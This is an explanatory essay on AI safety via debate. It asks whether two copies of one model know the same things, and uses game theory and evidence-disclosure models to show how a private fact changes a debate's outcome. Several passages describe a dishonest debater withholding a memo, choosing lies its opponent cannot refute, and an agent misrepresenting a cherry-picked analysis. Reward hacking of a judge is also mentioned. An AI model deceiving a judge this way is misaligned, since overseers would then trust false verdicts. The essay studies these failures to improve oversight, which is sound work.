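# Do opposing AI debaters know the same things? The equal-knowledge assumption in AI safety via debate

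## The debate game and what "identical knowledge" means

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue over a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss. The judge does not have to be able to find the answer alone. The hope is that each debater will expose the flaws in the other's case in order to win, and that the judge will be able to follow the arguments.

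Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while at OpenAI. They started from the problem that, in training on human feedback, a person can reward a good answer only if they can recognise one. In their example from the board game Go, a novice cannot judge a single move by AlphaZero, a superhuman Go program, but can ask another copy of AlphaZero for a countermove, then ask for a countermove to that, and so on until the end of the game, when anyone who knows the rules can count the score.

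In Go, both players see the whole board, so they have the same information about the game. Nothing guarantees this in a debate about the world, but the case for debate assumes that whatever one debater knows, the other knows too. The usual justification is that both debaters are copies of one model. How well this supports the assumption depends on what "know" means.

### The game and its central claim

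The simplest version of the game has five parts:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each debater maximises its own probability of winning.

The judge might be instructed to favour whichever debater said the most useful true thing. In this version, nobody tells the debaters which side to take. Many later experiments assign sides, with the honest debater defending the true answer and the dishonest debater defending a false one.

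Training uses self-play, in which one model plays both sides and the training algorithm makes winning play more likely. Programs had already reached superhuman strength at Go and chess this way. After training, users can skip the argument and take the answer from step 2. Debate is therefore mainly a source of reward during training, and a single transcript proves little. Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate at OpenAI, said in a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan that a win is evidence for the winner's answer only if the loser was bringing up all the relevant criticisms. A debater cannot bring up a criticism that depends on a fact it doesn't know.

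Irving and colleagues base their whole proposal on what they call the central claim, that in the debate game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. If the claim holds, they hope both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they can at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Each would look for details and counterarguments that the other missed. This is a little odd if the debaters know the same things in every respect, since they would then miss the same details.

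### One fact about a passport

The paper's worked example is the question "Where should I go on vacation?" One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then says that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for a trip to Bali, which makes Alaska look right. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, so Bali looks right again. The exchange continues until one debater no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns.

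The judge hears nothing about beaches or average temperatures, because the debate follows only one path through the huge tree of points and counterpoints that a full comparison would require. This keeps the debate short enough for a person to read, but it also means that a single fact can change the outcome. If Alice does not know about the passport, the debate stops at Bali after two moves. If she does know but Bob has never heard of expedited service, it stops at Alaska. Either debate would look finished to the judge, who cannot tell that a reply is missing.

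Irving and the philosopher Amanda Askell retold the story in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), with debaters called Red and Blue. Red, arguing for Alaska, "fails to think of additional points" and loses. Irving and Askell count this loss as evidence for Bali, provided Red is very good at debate and can predict which lines of argument are likely to win.

The example uses two kinds of fact. How long expedited service takes is general knowledge, which a model could have learned in training. But Alice must have read or looked up whether this traveller has a passport and when the trip starts. In the blog post that accompanied the paper, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), Alice "purportedly does research on our behalf", which at least suggests a source outside the model. Neither version explains how Bob would get the same information. If only Alice has opened the traveller's file,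 Bob can be a perfect copy of Alice and still not know whether the passport objection is true.

### What the 2018 proposal asks for

Irving and colleagues ask for less than identical knowledge. They require that both debaters see the question, which can include extra material. In one of their examples, the question is whether to interview a job candidate, and it comes with a résumé and links to past work. Both debaters therefore have the résumé, but Irving and colleagues don't specify whether both follow the links and read the same things there.

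They also require the two agents to be "approximately matched in strength", because a debater who is too strong might tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. They consider this easy to arrange, since self-play lets both agents use the same weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned in training. They suggest offsetting any advantage or disadvantage of speaking first with simultaneous statements, two debates with the order swapped, or a few bonus points for one side, as the second player gets in Go.

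So the argument from shared weights is an argument that the two debaters are equally capable. It does not prove that two running copies know the same things, and Irving and colleagues do not present it as a proof of that. They even point to one respect in which the copies differ. Players of Go or chess see the same board but not each other's thoughts, which, given limited computing power, makes the game behave partly like one with hidden information. (They suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations.)

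Later descriptions tend to shorten this. Barnes told Filan that "we probably want two copies of the same model", and Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes "two similar copies of a strong AI model". Both describe the set-up accurately, but a reader could easily infer "the same knowledge" from "the same model" without noticing the added assumption.

There is still a good reason to use copies. As Barnes described the goal, debate should bring out what a model already knows, so that people can ask it whether a plan has consequences they would dislike. It was not meant to supply knowledge the model lacks, so it will not help if a robot walks off a cliff because it does not know what cliffs are. A second copy of the same weights is an obvious choice of critic for bringing out what those weights contain. Using a copy becomes a problem when the answer depends on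 something outside the weights.

### Four things "same knowledge" can mean

People who say that two debaters know the same things may mean that the debaters have the same weights, receive the same context, go through the same reasoning in a particular run, or have the same access to outside sources such as a search engine or a company's files. A model's context is the text it receives in a run, including its instructions, any documents and the results of any tools it uses.

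Suppose a company wants to know whether it can promise a customer delivery by 1 March, and it runs two debaters from the same model. One debater has read a warehouse memo saying that a pump the order needs is out of stock until April. The other knows the question but hasn't seen the memo and can't search the company's files.

The dishonest debater, which argues that the company can deliver, has the memo showing that a part is out of stock. It leaves the memo out and talks about the company's excellent delivery record. The honest debater has identical weights, so it knows as much about supply chains as its opponent, but without the memo it can say only that parts sometimes run out, not that this one has. The stock-out is a private fact, one that only one debater has seen, and it determines the correct answer.

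In this case only the debaters' weights match. Their contexts differ by one memo, and their reasoning differs because only one has worked out that the missing pump stops the order. The honest debater also has no way to check.

Giving both debaters the memo gives them nearly the same context (each still has its own instructions about which side to defend), but it doesn't guarantee the same reasoning. Suppose the memo lists forty parts by number only, and the order form is in a separate attachment. One debater cross-checks the two lists and finds the pump. The other skims the stock figures and sees that most of them look fine. Both have read the fact, but only one has noticed it. If that debater cross-checked the lists in its hidden reasoning, the chain of thought it writes before it speaks, neither the judge nor the opponent sees that it did so.

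Or the company could leave the memo with one debater and let the other, honest debater search the files. The honest debater might then find the memo, but only if it thought to look for a stock report and the search returned the right one. Equal access gives both debaters the chance to learn a fact, which is weaker than both knowing it. The weights are the same in all of these variations.

Current training set-ups mix these kinds of sameness in this way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a single Google DeepMind model to play both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. A weaker model judges whether Alice's final answer is correct. The two roles share all their weights but get different prompts, and neither sees the other's chain of thought. Bob sees the problem and the solution Alice chose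 to show.

The training worked anyway. Kenton and colleagues compared it with ordinary RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), where the judge rules on a single model's output without hearing a critic. Under RLAIF, the model quickly learned to make the judge accept wrong answers. With debate, the judge's verdicts tracked the correct answers for much longer, and accuracy on problems held out from training peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for RLAIF. So debate can be useful when both debaters share one set of weights and each reasons privately.

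Mathematics is an easy subject for this test, however, because the problem statement contains everything needed to settle the answer, and a critic who doubts a step can redo it. A debater who lacks the warehouse memo can't check claims about it this way.

### Two different gaps

Debaters are supposed to know more than the judge. Irving and Askell list this among the conditions for a worthwhile experiment, since otherwise one could just ask the judge. In the same essay, they also ask that the two sides be "reasonably well matched", so that misleading the judge remains a losing strategy even when the debaters are not very good. Debate is meant to help a judge who knows less than the debaters, but a knowledge gap between the debaters themselves is a defect, because the judge relies on each of them to expose the other's misleading claims.

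The only experiment that Irving and colleagues ran in 2018 separates the knowledge gap between judge and debaters from any gap between the debaters themselves. Both debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only the six pixels they revealed, one per turn. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. With debate, and with the liar committed in advance to a particular wrong digit, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. This result is encouraging about debate when the judge sees much less than the debaters, but it doesn't show what would happen if each debater had seen only half the image.

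Equal knowledge between the debaters is not enough to make a debate useful, either. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin came up heads if the coin is never revealed. Even if both debaters saw it land, and so have identical and perfect knowledge of the result, the judge learns nothing. The judge needs a fact they can confirm once a debater points to it, such as a pixel or a verified quotation.

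The term "information asymmetry" causes confusion because much of the literature uses it for the gap between debaters and judge, not for a gap between the debaters. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), for instance, both debaters in an "information-asymmetric" debate read the source text and the judge sees only the transcript. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses the term the same way when it reviews earlier results, in which debate helped judges when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but did not consistently beat direct answering when there was no such text. Those debaters had read the same text, but someone who reads that debate works under information asymmetry could easily think the finding applies to debaters with unequal knowledge.

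The judge can also know less than the debaters in other ways. Irving raised this with Quanta Magazine, asking, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" Carro and colleagues recruited human judges with no expertise in the topics and hid no text from them. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Here too, both debaters came from one model, Claude Opus 4.5, and differed mainly in which statement they had to defend.

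Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that much empirical work has used symmetric debaters, who differ only in which of them speaks first. They would like to see more asymmetry in the debaters' roles, with one proposing and defending a solution while the other looks for flaws and assesses how plausible the evidence is. Debaters in these different roles can still read exactly the same documents. Far fewer experiments vary what the debaters know, for example by giving one a memo that the other has never seen.

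## How the honesty argument uses equal knowledge: refuting a lie and staying silent

The formal argument for debate assumes that both debaters have the same information, just as both chess players see the whole board. It depends on this assumption in two ways. The honest debater has to know whatever fact refutes a lie, and the judge, who can check very little, has to be able to treat an uncontested claim as true.

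### An opponent who knows every reply

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm, H, whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of its input. H reads a question and the debaters' statements and outputs true or false. Working alone, H can settle only easy questions, a class called P. If an AI system supplies evidence x for H to check, H can settle any question q whose "yes" has a short proof. These questions form the larger class NP, and the answer is "yes" when ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some x makes H accept.

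Debate adds an opponent. If Alice makes one statement x and Bob makes one reply y, Alice wins when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

which means that she has a statement that convinces H whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds another quantifier, ∃ for Alice and ∀ for Bob. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play answers every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues abbreviate this as DEBATE = PSPACE.

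The symbol ∀ introduces the assumption about knowledge because it covers every possible reply, including those a real Bob would never think of. Irving and colleagues explicitly give the debaters "arbitrary computational power", so the judge is the only participant in the model with limits.

One of their examples is counting the primes below some enormous number. Alice states the total for the whole range and for the lower half, which also fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and so on, until she is making a claim about a single number. H only has to do some addition and subtraction and test that number, without counting the primes.

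This works only because Bob can count primes as well as Alice can. If he has to guess, he will sooner or later pick a half where Alice's count is correct, and she can then defend it truthfully and win. Narrowing a range of about a million numbers to a single number takes twenty splits, so if Alice always puts her whole error into one half, a guessing Bob catches her about once in a million debates.

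The missing knowledge can be much more ordinary. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a debate in which one debater writes a large change to a program and the other reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value, and the coder traces through the function to defend it. When the reviewer questions one step, a call to a software library, the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the version in production differs from the documentation. The judge can check this quickly without understanding the rest of the program. But the winning reply depends on a fact about one company's servers. A reviewer with the same weights who couldn't see those servers would have had no answer to the coder's citation.

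Irving and colleagues don't expect real models to play perfectly. In a footnote, they say that a model's limited capacity can make a perfect-information game, where both players see every move, act like an imperfect-information one. A player who can't calculate far enough ahead is unsure where a move leads, a bit like a poker player who can't see the other hand.

Failing to work out a flaw is a different problem from never having seen the fact that exposes it. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into subclaims so difficult that nobody can find the false one. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, call this an obfuscated argument and stress that finding the flaw is computationally intractable for both debaters. The honest debater may have all the facts, and even know that there is a flaw, but be unable to find it. Prover-estimator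 debate can help because Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities to the subclaims of Alice, the prover, instead of searching for the flaw, and he needs not much more computation than she does. But no amount of computation will tell him what is in a memo he hasn't read. The proof for this protocol constructs Bob by repeatedly playing Alice against herself, which a real Bob couldn't do if her strategy drew on a file he can't open.

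Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that the theory has focused on the wrong one of these problems. They doubt that any physical computer will solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones, and they expect AI's advantage over people to lie more in facts it has learned about the world. If they are right, whether both debaters have learned the same facts matters a great deal. They also note that earlier theory lets both debaters know the judge's rule in advance. In their own model, the debaters have to learn the rule from verdicts, and in some cases two adversaries can never learn the right answers, while two cooperating debaters can learn them after only a fixed number of mistakes.

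### A world that both debaters can see

The 2018 proof uses only the judge H and the question, so it has no way to represent one debater having seen something the other hasn't. Later theory represents human judgement with an oracle, a source of answers that the judge can query but not inspect. This changes little, because there is one oracle for the whole game.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, put the world into the model explicitly. Their debate game goes like this:

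1. Chance picks one world, w, from a set of possible worlds, and both debaters see it along with the question.
2. The debaters choose their answers simultaneously.
3. They take turns making arguments.
4. The judge runs one experiment, which reveals something about w.
5. The debaters receive opposite payoffs, and the answer of the higher-scoring debater becomes the outcome. The error is the distance between that outcome and the truth.

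Because both debaters know w and hear every argument, the arguing stage is a game of perfect information. Each debater can work out how the debate would end for any pair of answers, and choose its own answer accordingly.

In one of several extensions to the game that Kovařík and Carey list, each debater receives an imperfect observation, I₁(w) or I₂(w), instead of seeing w itself. They think this is particularly relevant to questions about human preferences, such as which restaurant somebody should visit. They also suggest modelling debaters of unequal ability by running the same debating algorithm with different computing budgets. They don't analyse either extension, but their results for the basic game indicate roughly what effect private observations would have.

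Most of those results concern "feature debate", where the world is a list of numbered features and each debater reveals one per turn, for N turns each. The judge can verify any single feature. Kovařík and Carey exclude lies from this game because, they argue, an opponent could point out a false value and the judge could then test and penalise it. That argument holds only if the opponent knows the real value.

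"(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?" proves that feature debate reaches the truth whenever the answer depends on at most N features, where N is the number each debater can reveal, since either debater could then reveal all of them alone. With private observations, a debater can reveal only what it has seen, and how much this hurts depends on the question. One of the paper's hard cases is a question whose answer is "yes" when an odd number of the relevant features equal 1. If each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the judge's probability of "yes" stays at 50% until the last feature is revealed. An honest debater who has seen nine of ten such features therefore cannot move the judge if the opponent doesn't reveal the tenth.

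A gap in the honest debater's knowledge does less harm on questions with independent pros and cons. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some factor, and the judge's error depends only on how much evidence each side leaves out. Suppose all the evidence together favours the true answer by 2 to 1, but the honest debater hasn't seen one item that favours that answer by a factor of 4. If the debaters present everything else, the judge ends up at 2 to 1 against the truth. If the missing item were worth only a factor of 1.5, the judge would still favour the true answer.

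Kovařík and Carey also propose a common-sense test for debates that have gone wrong: swap the order of speaking and see whether the debaters' payoffs change much. This is a good test for last-word advantages, but it would probably miss a private fact, because changing the order doesn't tell a debater what is in a memo they haven't read.

### What hidden information does to a game

Complexity theorists studied two-player games with hidden information long before anyone proposed AI debate. In *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information*, Reif (1984) considered games in which part of each position is private to one player. Finding the winner of the hardest such games takes doubly exponential time, roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a position of size n, which is a 309-digit number when n = 10. Reif's games limit memory but can run for a very long time, so they are harder to solve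 than any debate with a fixed number of turns.

Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, studied something closer to debate. Two all-powerful players argue over whether the answer to a question is "yes", and a polynomial-time referee decides between them. The referee passes messages back and forth and can keep one player's messages from the other. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, surveys what such a referee can settle:

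| What the players see and remember | Questions the referee can settle |
|---|---|
| Both see everything | PSPACE |
| Both miss some messages but remember all they have seen | EXP, solvable in exponential time |
| The "yes" player also forgets | NEXP, where a "yes" has an exponentially long proof |
| The "no" player also forgets | coNEXP, the same for a "no" |

Hidden information seems to help, because it makes the complexity classes larger. A referee can ask a forgetful player related questions and look for contradictions, much as police do when they interview suspects separately. Buhl and colleagues note that debate also reaches NEXP with cross-examination, a rule that lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate.

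In all these games, both players read the same question from a common tape, and the referee decides what to hide. Each player misses only the opponent's conversation with the referee. The warehouse memo is more like a page missing from one player's copy of the question, and nobody hid it to catch a liar. These games therefore don't show that private facts are good for debate.

*Combinatorial Games with Incomplete Information*, by Li, Zanuttini and Ventos, proposes a closer match, a model where every move is public but the players don't have common knowledge of the game they are playing. The paper shows that computing optimal strategies is as hard in this model as in extensive-form games generally, the standard model of play over several turns, which also allows hidden moves. So having the debaters say everything in the open doesn't make the problem as easy as it is with perfect information.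 These are worst-case results, and an ordinary debate about a delivery date may be much easier. But they mean that DEBATE = PSPACE, a theorem about perfect information, can't simply be applied to debaters who have read different things.

### What silence tells the judge

Irving and colleagues built a website where people could play a version of debate with a photograph of a cat or a dog. Both debaters see the photograph, the judge doesn't, and each debater may reveal only one pixel in the whole game. They argue that this limit hardly matters, because Alice can also just say what colour a pixel is. If Bob knows that she is lying, he can use his one reveal on that pixel and win, so "not spending it is an admission that Alice is telling the truth". Alice can therefore establish the colour of dozens of pixels without revealing any.

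The same inference appears in their example of a long mathematical proof that the judge doesn't understand. The debaters agree on three statements about category theory and disagree about whether a fourth is true. A judge who has never seen the terms can still check whether the fourth follows from the other three. The judge's only reason to believe those three is that neither debater objected to them. Buhl and colleagues say this inference is built into classic debate protocols, since a debater who can't identify a flaw in the opponent's argument loses.

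In theory, a judge can read very little of a debate and treat an opponent's silence as evidence that a claim is true. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, proved that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to inspect only a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the size of the input. In a result included in Feigenbaum's survey, a judge who flips some coins reads only a constant number of bits, however long the debate. Reading so little is safe when an all-knowing opponent will refute a lie anywhere in the debate. With an ordinary opponent, the less the judge reads, the more the verdict depends on what that opponent happens to know.

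An illustration with invented numbers shows how quickly silence loses its value. Let p be the judge's probability, before the debate, that a claim is true, and let q be the chance that the opponent knows a false claim to be false. Suppose the opponent exposes every lie it recognises and never contests a true claim. A true claim then always passes in silence, and a false one passes with probability 1 − q. By Bayes' rule, the judge's belief after silence should be

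p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q))

For a claim that starts at even odds, p = 0.5, this gives:

| Chance q that the opponent knows a false claim is false | Belief after silence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.5 |

The formal argument lives in the top row, where silence is proof. In the bottom row the judge has learned nothing.

A judge also has to know q to make this calculation, and q varies with the subject, even for the same debater. The honest debater in the warehouse example might recognise 99% of false claims about supply chains in general and none about this pump. A judge who has learned from hundreds of past debates that silence is usually reliable will then wrongly trust the debater's silence about the pump.

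### Lies that fit the opponent's ignorance

The calculation so far treats the lie as random, but a debater that wants to win will choose its lie. For example, the dishonest debater might have ten equally persuasive lies to choose from, and the opponent might have an independent 0.9 chance of knowing that each one is false.

If the liar can tell which lies the opponent won't recognise, it needs only one such lie. The chance that at least one exists is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The opponent now fails to refute false claims 65% of the time instead of 10%, so the probability that an unrefuted claim is true falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65), or about 0.61. A judge who still treated silence as proof would be certain of claims that are true only 61% of the time.

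If the liar doesn't know which refutations the opponent lacks, it has to pick a lie blindly. Its lie then passes 10% of the time, however many it has to choose from, and the belief stays at 0.91. The opponent is equally well informed whether or not the liar knows its gaps. Against a liar who does know them, the opponent would need to know about 99% of the refutations, instead of 90%, to bring the belief back to 0.91. If that liar has fifty lies to choose from and the opponent knows 90% of the refutations, the opponent's silence is practically worthless as evidence because the belief is only 0.50.

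The result depends on the independence assumption. If all ten lies concern one document, the opponent has probably either read it and can refute all ten, or hasn't and can refute none. In that case, a safe lie exists only 10% of the time, though all ten lies are then safe. In real debates, the chance of a safe lie is probably between the two figures.

A liar can often tell what its opponent doesn't know, though this depends on the set-up. A debater may know that it received a file the other side didn't. The opponent's own arguments can also reveal what it is missing. An honest debater who says only that parts sometimes run out strongly suggests that it hasn't seen the memo about the pump. Identical weights may even help the liar, because they make it easier to guess what the opponent learned in training and therefore which lies to avoid. Kovařík and Carey observe that a debater can make much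 bolder claims when it is certain that the opponent won't get a chance to react. They are discussing the last turn of a debate, but an opponent who lacks the relevant fact can't react on any turn.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses the example of an AI agent doing a research project in quantitative social science. Nobody explicitly tells the agent not to compute hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then analyse the most surprising one, but any competent researcher would expect it not to. Suppose the agent does this anyway and then defends its paper in a debate. It knows which results it left out. If the opponent has only the finished paper, the agent can say that it planned this one analysis from the start, and the opponent will have no grounds to deny it.

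### A true fact that earns no credit

Unequal knowledge can also hurt a debater who tells the truth. Suppose the honest debater has read the memo, the dishonest one hasn't, and the judge can't open the company's files. The honest debater says the pump is out of stock until April. The dishonest debater replies that there is no reason to believe this, which is a fair objection from the judge's point of view.

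If both sides had seen the evidence, the honest debater could have challenged its opponent more effectively. In the photograph game, Alice points to a cat's green eye and Bob claims that it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would show green at the top or bottom of the thin rectangle she has drawn around it. Bob has to make his lie fit everything else in the picture, and eventually they disagree about a pixel that Alice can reveal. But an opponent who has never seen the memo can decline to believe it exists without offering a rival account of its contents.

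A judge who understands the problem will give the honest debater little credit. The opponent had no way to refute the memo, so its failure to do so isn't evidence that the memo is real. If dishonest debaters invent memos as often as honest ones really have them, mentioning a memo isn't evidence either. The judge must therefore doubt an honest debater's private fact as much as a liar's. Over many rounds of training, this would teach debaters to leave out true things they can't prove, even though debate is meant to bring out what a model knows.

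The problem mostly goes away if the judge can check the memo, for instance through a verified quotation. A debater's description of the memo isn't enough.

A debater who lacks the memo can also say so. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward debaters who admit ignorance and successfully argue that it is justified. In the original warehouse debate, the honest debater could argue that nobody should promise delivery by 1 March without a current stock report. The other side would then have to produce the report or explain why it hadn't. But the honest debater can make this argument only if it suspects that stock is the issue, and many other things could delay a pump.

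## What game theory says about unequally informed advocates

Since the 1980s, economists have studied how advocates with opposing interests inform a decision-maker, usually with courts, lobbying or expert advice in mind. Their models are useful here because they must specify who knows what and which claims the advocates can prove. The results depend heavily on both, and on how much the decision-maker knows about the advocates.

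### Evidence that an advocate can hide but not forge

Suppose a seller holds a certificate that grades a used car from 1 to 10, and the buyer knows that the seller has it. The seller of a grade 10 car shows the certificate. A buyer who sees no certificate can therefore rule out grade 10, so the seller of a grade 9 car shows it too, and so on down the grades. Economists call this unravelling, and it means the buyer can learn the grade from a single self-interested seller by assuming the worst about anyone who stays silent.

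Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between parties with provable information brings out everything relevant. Competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and knows which variables are relevant and what the parties want. Otherwise, competition is generally not enough, though it can make up for a decision-maker's naivety when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

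*Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (Demougin and Fluet, 2007) explains that any piece of evidence favours one litigant or the other. If both litigants have all the evidence, whichever one a piece favours will disclose it as long as disclosure is easy, so the judge only has to look at what they present.

This is among the most favorable results for AI debate in economics, since debaters in a zero-sum game have completely opposed interests. But it requires both sides to have access to the evidence. If only the dishonest debater has the warehouse memo about the missing pump, that debater will withhold it because it hurts their case, and a naive judge will never learn of it.

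### Believe a claim until somebody refutes it

Often nobody can prove the whole truth. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, found that a judge who knows that the speakers want different decisions needs "surprisingly little" proof.

*Language and Economics* (Lipman, 2002) illustrates this with a judge who must guess a number from 1 to 1,000, such as the damages that debater 2 owes debater 1. Both debaters know the number. Debater 1 wants a high guess and has no evidence. Debater 2 wants a low guess and can disprove any false number but can't directly prove the true one. There is time for two messages.

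The judge can end up with 998 numbers still possible if only debater 2 speaks, but can learn the answer exactly if debater 1 names a number and debater 2 replies. Debater 1's claim needs no support, and together with the one reply it is more useful to the judge than 500 messages from debater 2 alone. The judge believes debater 1's number unless debater 2 disproves it, in which case the judge makes the guess that is worst for debater 1. Debater 1 therefore does best by naming the true number, which nobody can disprove.

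The debaters can therefore have very unequal evidence, but a small change to the example shows that they can't have very unequal knowledge. Suppose debater 2 has no evidence 10% of the time, debater 1 can't tell when, and debater 1's payoff is the number the judge guesses. A false claim of 1,000 then earns 1,000 one time in ten and 1 otherwise, an average of 100.9, so debater 1 gains by lying whenever the true number is 100 or less. If all the numbers were equally likely at the start, only about 9% of unrefuted claims of 1,000 would be true, because ten lies would go unrefuted for every honest claim. A judge who worked this out would stop believing such claims, and the scheme would no longer work.

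Lipman and Seppi's general rule allows more speakers and more kinds of evidence:

1. A debater claims that the world is a certain way and presents evidence.
2. The judge accepts the claim provisionally.
3. If another debater refutes it and supports a different claim, the judge provisionally accepts that one instead.
4. The last claim standing is the verdict.

Some claims carry a burden of proof. Whoever says a memo exists, for example, has to produce it, because an existing memo can be shown, while it may be impossible to prove that there is no memo.

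The rule also requires what Lipman and Seppi call refutability. If any available evidence contradicts a false claim, some evidence must both contradict it and meet the burden of proof for the true claim. Lipman considers this a weak condition. It holds, for example, when debaters can prove that a firm earned at least a certain profit but can't prove that it isn't hiding more.

To prove that the rule works, suppose a debate ended on a false claim. Because the debaters' preferences conflict, at least one of them would have preferred the truth. That debater could have used their turn to refute whatever false claim was standing and replace it with the true one, which nobody could have refuted afterwards. So ending on the false claim was not an equilibrium.

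Lipman gives every debater the same evidence for simplicity, but the proof only requires that the debater who prefers the truth knows it and holds the refutation. What the other debater knows makes no difference at that step. In the warehouse example, the argument still works if the dishonest debater has never seen the memo, as long as the honest debater can produce it. It fails if only the dishonest debater has the memo. The people running a debate don't know in advance which side is right, so they have to give both sides what the honest debater needs.

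A knowledge gap between debaters matters more when the debate is too short for them to reveal everything they know. In a model by Glazer and Rubinstein that Lipman summarises, each of five points favours one debater or the other. Both debaters know which points favour whom, and the judge wants to know who has the majority. If each debater may only show one favourable point, without claiming anything about the rest, the judge's best rule gets 3 of the 32 possible cases wrong. If the first debater may also claim that a set of points is favourable, and loses if the second disproves any of them, the judge makes no mistakes.

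Suppose the second debater can't see one of the five points. In 6 of the 32 cases, the first debater has only two points but would have a majority with the hidden one. If it knows which point its opponent hasn't seen, it can falsely claim that point and win all six cases, which is twice as many errors as the judge made without any claims. If it has to guess which point is hidden, the false claim succeeds in two of the six on average.

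### Who should lose when nobody produces the evidence

In the car example, the buyer knew that the seller had a certificate. *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) considers an arbitrator who can verify what the parties submit but not how much they know. A party that stays silent might then be hiding something or might not know, which weakens the unravelling argument. Shin still finds equilibria in which the arbitrator can follow a simple rule, adjusted for how well informed each side is likely to be.

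A small example in the same style shows what the adjustment does. Yes argues that the company can deliver the pump by 1 March, and No argues that it can't. A stock report settles the question and is equally likely to favour either side. Each debater may or may not have the report, independently of the other, and shows it only if it helps their case. If neither shows it, the judge has to decide knowing only that neither did.

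Suppose Yes has the report 80% of the time and No has it 40% of the time. The judge then hears nothing 20% of the time when the report favours Yes, and 60% of the time when it favours No. Silence is therefore three times as likely when No is right, so a judge who hears nothing should rule against Yes. The burden of proof falls on the better-informed debater because that debater's silence is more suspicious.

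The table keeps the average at 60% and varies only how unequal the two debaters are.

| Chance that Yes has the report | Chance that No has it | Chance that Yes is right, given silence | Wrong verdicts overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 100% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Unequal knowledge helps the judge in the bottom row. Yes always has the report there, so the judge knows exactly what Yes's silence means, as in the car example. An arbitrator who investigated alone and found the report 60% of the time would get 20% of verdicts wrong.

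Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, proved a more general version of this comparison. An arbitrator who hears two opposed parties does strictly better than one who investigates alone, even if the lone arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from placing the burden of proof well. In an earlier draft, Shin (1996) attributes this advantage to increasing marginal returns from improving one party's information. In the table, each extra ten percentage points for the better-informed debater reduces error by five percentage points, while an improvement for the other debater doesn't reduce error unless that debater becomes the better informed of the two.

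This seems to count against the equal-knowledge assumption only if the judge knows which debater is better informed. A judge who is mistaken about that can make many more errors. In the 80/40 case, a judge who wrongly believed that the debaters were equally informed would have no reason to favor either side after silence, and tossing a coin would raise the error rate from 10% to 20%. A judge who had the inequality backwards would rule for Yes after silence, which would raise the error rate to 30%.

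Demougin and Fluet analyze a richer version set in a negligence trial. Both parties always have one file. The plaintiff can get a second file with probability *v* and the defendant with probability *u*, and neither party nor the court knows who has it. They want verdicts that encourage people to take care, rather than verdicts that are right most often, but the court still has to interpret silence.

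In their numerical example, one version of the first file slightly favors the defendant. Its likelihood ratio is 0.90, meaning that a careless defendant is 0.90 times as likely as a careful one to leave such a file. If *u* is 0.8, *v* is 0.6 and nobody produces the second file, the ratio rises to 1.15 and the defendant should lose. Another version of the first file points to carelessness, with a ratio of 1.72. If the plaintiff is the better-informed party instead, with the probabilities reversed, that ratio falls to 0.95 and the plaintiff should lose. The judge can't determine the correct verdict from the visible evidence without some idea of who could have produced more.

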